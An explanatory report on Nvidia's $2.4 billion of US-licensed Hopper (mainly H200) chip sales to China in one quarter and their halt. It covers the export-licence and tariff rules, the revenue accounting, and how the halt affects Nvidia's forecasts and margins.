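# Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China: $2.4 billion in one quarter, then none

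## Hopper chips and the terms on which China could buy them

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the processors that other companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. On 17 November 2026 it disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper processors to customers in China during the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the shipments had stopped and that Nvidia's revenue forecast included no more of them. The sales were legal only because the US government had licensed them. Under the licensing arrangement, which was less than a year old, chips made in Taiwan went through the United States, which taxed them before they continued to China.

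### What the chips do

A data center AI chip multiplies and adds numbers very fast. A neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights. Running it means multiplying data by those weights and adding up the results, billions of times. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Developers need such chips both to train a model, by running it on examples and adjusting the weights, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference.

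A chip's usefulness depends partly on its raw arithmetic speed, which US officials measure as "total processing performance". This is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200, the strongest Hopper chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800.

The other half is memory bandwidth, the rate at which weights travel from memory to the arithmetic units. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each taking up one byte. To produce the next word fragment of an answer, the chip has to read through all 70 gigabytes. At the H200's 4,800 gigabytes per second that takes about 15 milliseconds, and at the 3,350 of the older H100 about 21, however fast the arithmetic is. (Operators soften this by answering many users in one pass.)

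| Chip | Generation | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H100 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H100 opened the Hopper generation in 2022. The H200 is the same processor with more and faster memory. Nvidia built the H20 for China with about a seventh of the H200's computing speed and nearly all of its memory bandwidth, which made it poor for training but still quite good for inference. Blackwell and then Vera Rubin followed Hopper. In its November results, Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, as its most advanced platform. Cloud companies including CoreWeave and Google already had it, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's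 filing. By the time China could buy the H200, it was two generations old but far stronger than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell there since 2023.

### From the 2022 controls to ten approved buyers

An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer or destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides on licence applications for chips together with other agencies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no default answer.

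The bureau first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, when the H100 was new. Those limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the bureau changed the thresholds to cover these versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. The requirement worked as a ban, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and supply commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed a deal under which the government would take 15% of the revenue. The government later made payment a condition of selling the H200 as well.

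Press accounts disagree about when Trump allowed sales of the H200. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) places the approval in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, is more exact. It reports that Trump promised the sales after a 2025 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and that the rules were eased in January. A legal summary on JD Supra dates Trump's announcement to 8 December 2025. He said he would allow sales of the H200 and a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. The regulations did not change until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, moving these chips from presumption of denial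 to case-by-case review.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. All three Hopper chips in the table qualify, while the Blackwell chip meets neither performance limit. The bureau expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. In a bureau press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

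Washington then approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. That figure, from Reuters via AsiaOne, is undated. The approvals can't be dated from the January rule, which sets out how officials judge applications but names no buyers, and US law keeps individual licence applications confidential. At least some of these licences were granted between 15 January, when case-by-case review began, and 21 August, when *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported on the technology site Tom's Hardware that the first chips were arriving. James understood the US allowance to be up to 100,000 chips per company. A week later, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) also reported that shipments had begun. By then, seven months after the rule, Beijing had its own restrictions on H200 imports.

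### One chip's route to China

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, but a chip shipped directly from there to mainland China would have almost no chance of a licence. The bureau offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for exports from anywhere else. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes the route through the United States to the government's wish to collect its 25% tariff. That is probably the main reason, but the licence rule would require the detour even without a tariff, because a laboratory on US soil has to test each shipment before it can leave.

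The tariff applies when the chip enters the United States. Trump imposed it on 14 January 2026 through Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It took effect on the same day as the licence rule. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten to impair national security. The Commerce Secretary had reported such a threat on 22 December 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% fee. The finding was based on US dependence on foreign factories, since the country consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

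This is an odd basis for a charge on chips that only pass through the United States, because taxing them does not obviously make American data centers less dependent on Taiwan. The more likely reason for using an import duty is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which ruled out a direct fee on sales to China.

The proclamation describes the chips by two narrow bands of performance, without naming the H200. The H200 falls in the band that covers total processing performance from 14,000 to 17,500 and bandwidth from 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X fits the second band, and Supply Chain Dive reported that a White House fact sheet names both chips. On the figures in the table above, the H100 and the H20 fall outside both bands, so a licensed shipment of either would apparently owe nothing under this proclamation.

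Most H200s that enter the United States are also exempt from the tariff. Trump exempted chips for US data centers adding more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, for repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial uses, and for the public sector. That leaves chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback. Trump ruled that out here; otherwise the tariff would have raised very little from chips bound for China. If an H200 had a customs value of $30,000, the duty would be $7,500, and the US Treasury would keep it after the chip left the country. The duty is based on the chip's value at the border, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays.

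A laboratory must then test the chips before they can go to the approved buyer. It must be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips perform as the licence application described, and may test only a sample from each batch. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using it until that exporter finds another.

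The exporter must first certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that it meets a number of conditions, some of which protect American customers. Exports to China must not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. The total computing power of a given model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total US customers have received of that model. The US total includes every delivery since the model first shipped to US customers, so the cap was probably loose for the H200, which has been on sale since 2024.

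The security conditions concern who ends up using the chips. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological purposes, and describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The buyer must screen its own customers, because a barred organisation could otherwise rent the chips over the internet. The exporter must therefore list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer runs a cloud service, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless the bureau agrees.

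How well these conditions work depends on the buyers' honesty. Nvidia would learn who rents computing time in a data center in China mostly from the data center's owner, and would pass the information on. The bureau promised to check "relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate, but did not commit to inspections. The laboratory test is much firmer evidence, but it establishes only what the chip is, not how anyone later uses it.

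Exports to Chinese companies' data centers outside China fell under a different policy, and in January the bureau kept the presumption of denial for them. Washington issued a further rule on foreign data centers on 16 November 2026, after the quarter had closed.

### How and when Nvidia reports

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 closed on 25 January 2026, according to Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). The third quarter of fiscal 2027 therefore ran from 27 July to 25 October 2026, which includes the August deliveries. The numbering is easy to get wrong, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints the company's announcement under a headline with the wrong fiscal year. The fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13 and ends on 31 January 2027.

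Figures for a quarter come out in stages. Nvidia published its results release, which gives the main totals and the forecast, on 17 November at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, and submitted it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, on Form 8-K. The earnings call began at 2 p.m. On these calls, executives read prepared remarks and answer financial analysts' questions, often giving details that the release lacks. Kress gave the account of the Hopper shipments on this call. The quarterly filing, Form 10-Q, is longer and more formal, with full financial statements, notes and updated legal risks. The chief executive and the finance chief personally certify it, and a company of Nvidia's size must submit it within 40 days of the end of the quarter.

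Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful Hopper chip, to comply with the export controls the United States tightened in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it to China. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

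## The $2.4 billion in licensed sales

Kress told analysts on the 17 November call that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China in the third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, and the Reuters text on AsiaOne both give this figure. Reuters reported no breakdown by chip, buyer or month.

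The wording of the $2.4 billion figure excludes some of the ways Chinese companies get computing power from Nvidia's chips. "Licensed" excludes smuggled chips, and "to China" apparently excludes chips that Chinese companies use in data centers abroad, for which the US government had kept its presumption of denial anyway. "Data center products" excludes gaming cards but is broader than "chips", because Nvidia also sells its processors mounted on boards of eight. The total may also include other equipment sold with them.

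### Whether the total includes the H20

Washington has granted licences for both the H20 and the H200, but the H200 probably accounts for all or nearly all of the money.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Kress said the company had shipped "Hopper 200 products" under US licences to customers based in China. In November she referred only to Hopper, though she may have been shortening the name. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also links the halted sales to the H200, but as the reporter's background rather than a statement from Nvidia.

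Nvidia's accounts also indicate that it sold few of its written-off H20s in the six months to July 2026. The company wrote off much of its H20 stock in April 2025. When it sells a written-off chip, it reverses part of that charge and reports the reversal as a "release". In its August results, Nvidia (2026) reported zero H20 releases for the quarter ended April 2026 and "insignificant" releases for the quarter ended July.

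Profit margins also suggest that the shipments were not old H20 stock. Kress said in August that the Hopper shipments were "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning that they earned less profit per dollar of sales than Nvidia's average. Old H20 chips would have raised the average, because a written-off chip costs almost nothing on the books and nearly the whole price counts as profit.

The August call and results came two months before the third quarter ended, so the $2.4 billion could still include a few H20s. They would make little difference except to the amount of tariff owed, because the tariff apparently does not apply to H20s.

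### A small share of revenue, a larger share of the surprise

Nvidia reported third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion in Data Center revenue, which comes from sales of chips, systems and networking for data centers. Total revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a day, so the $2.4 billion in licensed sales equaled less than two days' revenue. The licensed sales were larger relative to Nvidia's revenue growth, and larger still relative to the amount by which Nvidia beat expectations.

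| Third-quarter measure | Amount, $ billion | Contribution of licensed sales |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 115.8 | 2.1% |
| Data Center revenue | 107.6 | 2.2% |
| Rise in total revenue from the second quarter | 19.6 | about 8% to 12% |
| Total revenue above the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast | 7.8 | 31% |
| Total revenue above consensus | 6.7 | up to 36% |
| Data Center revenue above consensus | 5.7 | up to 42% |

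*Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports revenue of $115.844 billion, up from $96.221 billion in the second quarter. The second quarter also included some licensed sales. In August, Kress put them at less than 1% of the quarter's $89.0 billion in Data Center revenue, or below $0.89 billion. Licensed sales therefore grew by between $1.5 billion and $2.4 billion, which gives the range in the table. The upper figure, which assumes no licensed sales in the second quarter, would be 12% of the rise in total revenue.

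Revenue rose 103% from a year earlier. Without the licensed sales to China, it would have risen 99%, so those sales added about four percentage points to growth.

Before Nvidia published its third-quarter results, analysts' average estimate (the consensus) was $109.1 billion for revenue and $101.87 billion for Data Center revenue, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Nvidia beat the revenue estimate by about $6.7 billion. The licensed sales could account for 36% of the difference, but only if analysts had assumed there would be none.

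They had good reason to assume so. Nvidia's August forecast was $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, and the company said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". Compute here means processors and the systems built around them, as distinct from networking. Because Nvidia said it had left these sales out, the comparison with the forecast's midpoint is more reliable than the comparison with consensus. The sales made up 31% of the revenue above that midpoint.

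Individual analysts' assumptions are harder to know. Kress disclosed on the August call that shipments had already begun, and attributed the zero in the forecast to "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty", so an attentive analyst could have added something for China. If every analyst had added $0.9 billion, roughly the most that Nvidia could have sold there in the second quarter, the surprise from China would have been $1.5 billion, or 22% of the beat. Consensus was only $1.1 billion above the midpoint of the forecast, so it is unlikely to have included large Chinese sales unless analysts were pessimistic about everything else.

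Most of the beat came from other business. Without the $2.4 billion in licensed sales, revenue would still have been $113.4 billion, which is $4.3 billion above consensus and more than $3 billion above the top of Nvidia's own guidance range.

The effect on profit was probably smaller still. Adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share, 20 cents above the $2.48 that Wheatley gives as Wall Street's target. If the licensed sales had earned Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75%, they would have added roughly 6 cents a share after tax. Since Kress had described such shipments in August as less profitable than average, 6 cents is best read as an upper limit. (This is an estimate, which assumes a tax rate of about 17% and no extra operating costs.)

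All these proportions may overstate how much the licensed sales added to Nvidia's business. Kress said in August that supply was limiting the company's growth and that memory was especially scarce, and the H200 uses a lot of memory. If Nvidia could have used that memory, or the factory capacity, for newer systems for other customers, it would have earned some of the $2.4 billion anyway. Exporters have to certify that licensed sales do not divert factory capacity in this way, but an outsider can't check that from the accounts.

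### Licensed and China-specific sales by quarter

Nvidia does not regularly publish figures for these sales, so the table is compiled from the company's results and earnings calls. "No figure" marks quarters without a separate number for sales of H20 or H200 chips to China.

| Quarter ended | Chip | Sales, $ billion | Nvidia's total revenue, $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | H20 | about 4.6 (estimate) | 44.1 | about 10% |
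| 27 July 2025 | H20 | none to China | 46.7 | 0% |
| 26 October 2025 | H20 | about 0.05 | 57.0 | 0.1% |
| 25 January 2026 | H20 or H200 | no figure | 68.1 | unknown |
| 26 April 2026 | H20 or H200 | no figure | 81.6 | unknown |
| 26 July 2026 | H200 | below 0.89 | 96.2 | below 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | Hopper, probably H200 | 2.4 | 115.8 | 2.1% |

The April 2025 figure is inferred from the following quarter's results. The summary attached to the transcript *NVIDIA Corporation Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports that H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in that quarter, and Nvidia (2025) reports about $650 million in H20 sales to a customer outside China in the same period. Adding the two gives about $4.6 billion for the quarter before. Presumably almost all of that went to China, most of it before the April licence requirement.

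Sales to China then stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government began issuing H20 licences in July 2025 and that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received them, but the July quarter included no H20 revenue from China. Kress noted at the time that the US government had not published a regulation implementing its 15% share of the proceeds.

A full quarter later, H20 revenue was still only about $50 million, according to the summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, which attributes the weakness to restrictions in China and geopolitical problems. That figure covers all H20 sales, so the Chinese part may have been lower. Well before the H200 arrived, a US licence was not enough to produce sales.

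Nvidia's licensed sales in the next two quarters were most likely zero or close to it. Washington moved the H200 to case-by-case review only ten days before the January quarter ended, and the press reported no deliveries until August.

So the $2.4 billion was almost certainly the highest quarterly total for licensed sales so far, and at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's. It was more than the roughly $2 billion that all Hopper sales, to all customers, had brought in a year earlier, according to the same summary. Nvidia's other customers had mostly switched to newer chips, and China was probably the largest remaining market for Hopper.

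The sales made up about a fiftieth of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, a much smaller share than China sales had in early 2025. The weaker H20 then brought in $4.6 billion in a quarter, nearly twice as much money and about a tenth of revenue. Part of the decline in share came from Nvidia's growth, as its total revenue rose to 2.6 times its earlier size over the next 18 months. At that size, another $4.6 billion quarter would have been only 4% of revenue.

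### When a shipped chip counts as revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue from a product when control of it passes to the customer. Accountants look at who holds legal title, who bears the loss if the goods are damaged, who has possession and whether the customer now owes the money. An order does not count as revenue, and a company records a deposit as a liability until it delivers the product. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing for the period ended July that its main accounting policies had not changed materially since its annual report, so there is no sign of a special rule for licensed chips.

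Nvidia records no sale while an H200 bound for China is still in Taiwan or going through US customs and testing. After that, the timing depends on when the contract transfers control to the buyer. If control passes when a carrier collects the chip in the United States, Nvidia records the sale that day, even if Chinese customs officers later hold the shipment. If control passes at the buyer's data center, Nvidia can't record the sale until the chip arrives there.

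Nvidia can record a sale before the customer pays. On the August call, Kress said customers pay an average of 60 days after a sale, so some of the money for the third-quarter shipments may have arrived after the quarter closed or may not have arrived yet.

These rules may explain why accounts differ on when the shipments began. Tom's Hardware reported on 21 August that the first H200s were reaching China, but Kress' second-quarter figure means that Nvidia had recorded some sales by 26 July. Both can be right if Nvidia recorded the sales when the chips left and the press reported their arrival. Washington must also have granted at least one licence by 26 July.

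The rules matter more for the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales for the second and third quarters totaled less than $3.3 billion. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost about $5,500, which is far too little for an H200. If Reuters' figure is roughly right, Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as licensed sales to China by 25 October.

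### How many chips, and how much tariff

Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, and large buyers negotiate their own, so any estimate of how many chips the $2.4 billion bought depends on an assumed price. That sum would buy 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, 80,000 at $30,000, or 60,000 at $40,000. These estimates are probably a little high if part of the money went on boards and other equipment.

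Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Six to ten purchases of that size would match the estimate, and Washington had approved 10 buyers. This is only a rough check, because Reuters did not give the number of companies and "recent months" may include time outside the quarter. Still, a total in the tens of thousands fits both sources, while several hundred thousand would not.

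On these estimates, China bought far less than Washington was willing to allow. Tom's Hardware understood the limit to be 100,000 chips for each of the 10 buyers, so even the high estimate of 96,000 chips is less than a tenth of what they could have ordered together. 80,000 H200s have about the same total processing performance as 35,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The 25% tariff on these sales was an estimated $0.6 billion at most. The actual amount depends on the chips' customs value, which was probably lower than the $2.4 billion in sales. If Nvidia set its prices to recover the duty, so that the $2.4 billion covered both the chips and the tax, the customs value would be about $1.92 billion and the duty about $0.48 billion. If the declared value was only half the final price, the duty would be about $0.3 billion.

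Even the lower amounts would noticeably reduce Nvidia's profit on the chips if Nvidia paid the duty itself. On a product where Nvidia would normally make 75 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales, a 25% duty on the full price would leave 50 cents. This may be why Kress described the Hopper shipments as less profitable than average, although lower prices for an old chip or more expensive memory would have the same effect. At a 50% margin, the licensed sales would have lowered Nvidia's overall adjusted gross margin for the third quarter by only about half a percentage point, to the reported 74.9%.

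The $0.6 billion ceiling applies only to chips Nvidia had sold by 25 October, but the importer owes the duty whether or not a Chinese buyer takes delivery. If the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had followed the licensed route, the US Treasury would already have collected duty on them, and its total receipts could be several times higher.

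## A forecast with no licensed sales to China

In its results release of 17 November, which TechPowerUp reprints, Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, and said it "is not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". On the call that followed, Kress told analysts that the forecast included no licensed Hopper products. She added, according to AsiaOne, that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China".

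Nvidia reported a halt only in its remark about shipping. A company can leave sales out of its forecast while still making them, as Nvidia did in August, when it was already shipping licensed Hopper chips. It then sold $2.4 billion of them in the third quarter.

Kress' remark about the forecast adds almost nothing to the written version, which is broader because it covers any data center processor Nvidia might sell in China.

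AsiaOne reports that Kress did not explain why the shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. "No longer" also doesn't specify when they stopped, which could have been before the third quarter closed on 25 October or in the three weeks after. AsiaOne's summary that there were "no current plans" for more goes a little further than the sentence it quotes, which describes only the present.

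Nvidia could also record fourth-quarter sales despite a halt in shipments. If its contracts transfer control on delivery, chips that left the United States earlier could still become revenue. For example, if Nvidia still controlled the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong and Beijing admitted a tenth of them, Nvidia would record $1.8 billion at $30,000 per chip.

### Six forecasts in a row without China

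In May 2025, a month after the H20 licence requirement, Nvidia told investors that lost sales to China would reduce its next quarter's revenue by about $8 billion. From August 2025, it stopped treating those sales as a shortfall and left them out of its forecasts.

S&P Global wrote that that first outlook, which included no H20 revenue from China, disappointed the market because some analysts had expected a forecast above $56 billion. Kress said at the time that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. The problems didn't ease, and H20 sales came to about $50 million.

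In November, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress extended the forecast's China exclusion from the H20 to all Data Center compute. Nvidia repeated the broader exclusion in February, May and August 2026. The August version appears both in Kress' spoken remarks and in *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the finance chief's written notes published with Nvidia's results.

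| Forecast published | For the quarter ended or ending | What Nvidia left out | What it then sold to China, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | October 2025 | H20 revenue from China | at most about 0.05 |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | Data Center compute revenue from China | no figure |
| February 2026 | April 2026 | the same | no figure |
| May 2026 | July 2026 | the same | below 0.89 |
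| August 2026 | October 2026 | the same | 2.4 |
| November 2026 | January 2027 | the same | not yet known |

In November 2026, Nvidia excluded China from its forecast for the sixth time in a row. The exclusion had become a poor guide to actual sales, because the company had also left out China in May and August and then sold there anyway. An analyst could reasonably have expected another $2 billion or $3 billion in sales there over the winter, but Kress' statement about shipments removed the basis for that estimate.

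After the H20 ban in 2025, Nvidia had to lower its forecast to investors because it had been counting on those sales. The 2026 halt didn't require a similar cut, since Nvidia had never included the lost sales in a forecast.

### Whether Nvidia "abandoned" China

Some of the coverage went further than Kress did. The photograph on Technopolis News' article has "nvidia-is-abandoning-china" in its file name, which may be left over from an earlier headline. "Abandoning" implies a deliberate and permanent exit, but Kress described neither a decision nor an end date, and she was talking about one licensed product family.

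The published text of the Technopolis News article describes the product more carefully but wrongly reports that Nvidia "will stop" selling the H200 in China. Kress said the shipments had already stopped. The article also credits the announcement with ending a tariff loophole. Nvidia cannot do that by stopping sales, because the licence rule and the tariff are acts of the US government.

Bloomberg's headline in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, correctly puts the halt in the present but broadens "licensed Hopper data center products" to AI chips in general. CBS News described the products more accurately, as "some AI data center chips", but it too put the halt in the future.

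*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, "excluding Chinese data center revenue from its quarterly forecast". Readers would probably take the exclusion as a consequence of the halt, but Nvidia had been making it for over a year. The summary also omits the word "compute", which would have left open the possibility of networking sales.

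The best evidence for a broader retreat is a remark by Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board. He said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to the Deccan Chronicle. His remark describes the market and is consistent with either a permanent exit or a pause while the company waits to see what the two governments do.

### $130 billion over 14 weeks

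Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, runs from $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. Another $2.4 billion of licensed sales would fall within the $3.9 billion margin of error, so if shipments resumed at the third quarter's pace, an outsider could not tell from total revenue alone. The previous forecast, made in August, was $108 billion plus or minus 2%, a margin of $2.2 billion, which is slightly less than those sales.

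The fourth quarter has an extra week, which makes its headline growth misleading. The $130 billion midpoint is 12% above the third quarter's $115.8 billion. Spread evenly over 14 weeks, it comes to about $9.3 billion a week, or $120.7 billion for a normal 13-week quarter.

| Point in the forecast range | Revenue for 14 weeks, $ billion | Equivalent for 13 weeks, $ billion | Growth on the third quarter | Growth if licensed sales are removed from the third quarter |
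|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 126.1 | 117.1 | 1% | 3% |
| Midpoint | 130.0 | 120.7 | 4% | 6% |
| High | 133.9 | 124.3 | 7% | 10% |

The last two columns both compare periods of 13 weeks. The final column is the fairer test of the continuing business because it excludes the licensed sales from the third quarter, just as Nvidia excluded them from its fourth-quarter forecast.

By either measure, Nvidia is forecasting a slowdown. The midpoint of its August forecast was 12% above the second quarter, without an extra week, and actual growth was 20%. Nvidia now expects 4% growth. Leaving out China explains about two points of the eight-point difference between the two forecasts, but not the other six.

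Caution is the most likely explanation, since Nvidia beat its last forecast by $7.8 billion. But the estimate also assumes that revenue is spread evenly across the weeks. Large customers take delivery of whole racks in batches, and a week with a public holiday may bring in less than an ordinary one. If the extra week contributed only $5 billion, underlying growth would be about 8%.

### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

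Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Nvidia reported an adjusted gross margin of 74.9% for the third quarter and forecast 71% to 72% for the fourth. The midpoint of that range is 3.4 percentage points lower, which on $130 billion of revenue means about $4.4 billion less gross profit than at the third-quarter margin.

The margin forecast predates the halt, although both appeared in the results of 17 November. Kress had given the same range on 26 August, while the H200s were shipping, when she said margins would reach their low point in the fourth quarter, at 71% to 72%. She blamed component prices.

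Memory was the main problem. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were heading higher. Nvidia had already arranged to raise its own prices, but the increases take effect only in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, so for one quarter it pays higher costs without charging more. After that, Kress expected a margin of 72% to 73%. The company repeated both ranges in November, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a summary of the call by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the revised pricing for fiscal 2028 to rising costs.

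The only link Nvidia has drawn between China and its margin is that licensed Hopper chips have a lower margin than the company's average, so losing those sales should raise the average rather than lower it. If the chips had a 50% margin, they would have lowered the third-quarter margin by about half a point, and the fall in the rest of the business's margin would be closer to four points than to three and a half.

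### Write-downs and purchase commitments

The halt could also have cost Nvidia money through unsold chips and parts it had promised to buy. The H20 licence requirement in April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for such losses, which cut that quarter's gross margin by about 10 percentage points.

Nvidia took no charge on that scale in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. A note in its August commentary shows that the company includes H20 charges in its adjusted results. If it treated the H200 the same way, a $4.5 billion write-down would have lowered the adjusted margin by nearly four points. The margin was 74.9%, only a tenth of a point lower than in the second quarter and almost a full point above the middle of Nvidia's forecast.

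Nvidia could still have taken a smaller charge. One of half a billion dollars would have lowered the margin by about 0.4 points, which a better mix of products elsewhere could have hidden. The natural place to look for such a charge is the notes to the quarterly filing, Form 10-Q. Nvidia usually files it on results day, but this time it told investors to expect the filing in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). On 17 November investors therefore had little evidence besides the margin.

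Nvidia could still take a charge in the fourth quarter if the halt lasts and it is left with unsold chips. The forecast gives no sign of one, since Nvidia did not lower the margin range it had set in August.

There is less reason to expect an inventory write-down on the H200 than there was on the H20. Few customers outside China wanted the slower H20, but the H200 has buyers elsewhere. In the Eastmoney translation of the November call, Kress said that some customers renting Hopper chips on multi-year contracts were renewing at up to twice the original price. Nvidia could probably find other buyers for H200s still in Taiwan or the United States. Chips already in Hong Kong would be harder to resell, and whoever owns them bears that risk.

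Nvidia's purchase commitments, which are its promises to suppliers, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, according to its August commentary. They had reached $390 billion by the end of the third quarter, Shilov reports. The August commentary breaks the commitments down by type and year but doesn't list China or Hopper separately, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the money was meant for the halted chips.

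If Nvidia had ordered the parts for another $2.4 billion of licensed sales, at a 50% margin, they would have cost $1.2 billion, only 0.3% of its commitments. Much of the memory may also be usable in other products, though different chips need different kinds, and Nvidia has not published the mix.

### A higher forecast for fiscal 2028

On the same call, Kress raised her forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, to roughly 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). In August she had expected about 70%.

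The new percentage also applies to a larger base. The first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would take Nvidia to about $741 billion. On that base the extra five points are worth $21 billion. (Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks and fiscal 2028 has 52, so growth in revenue per week would be slightly higher, at about 78%.)

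In Eastmoney's abridged, AI-assisted translation, Kress attributed the increase to better support from suppliers. She said the outlook took into account how ready data centers were to receive the equipment, how strong and durable end demand was, and whether customers could finance their purchases, but the translation does not list China as a factor.

The exclusion of China is less certain for the fiscal 2028 forecast than for the fourth-quarter one. The written exclusion appears under the quarterly outlook. Kress spoke of "our forward outlook" in August and "our guidance" in November, and either phrase could also cover the following year. That broader reading seems more natural, especially because Nvidia has left China out of every quarterly forecast since the summer of 2025.

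Either way, the amounts are small. Four quarters of licensed sales at the third quarter's rate would bring in $9.6 billion, or a little over two points of growth, which is less than half of what Kress had just added. Nvidia may lose less than that. In August Kress called the 70% forecast "supply-constrained" and expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, so other customers would probably take up any capacity the halt frees.

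## How investors and financial analysts responded

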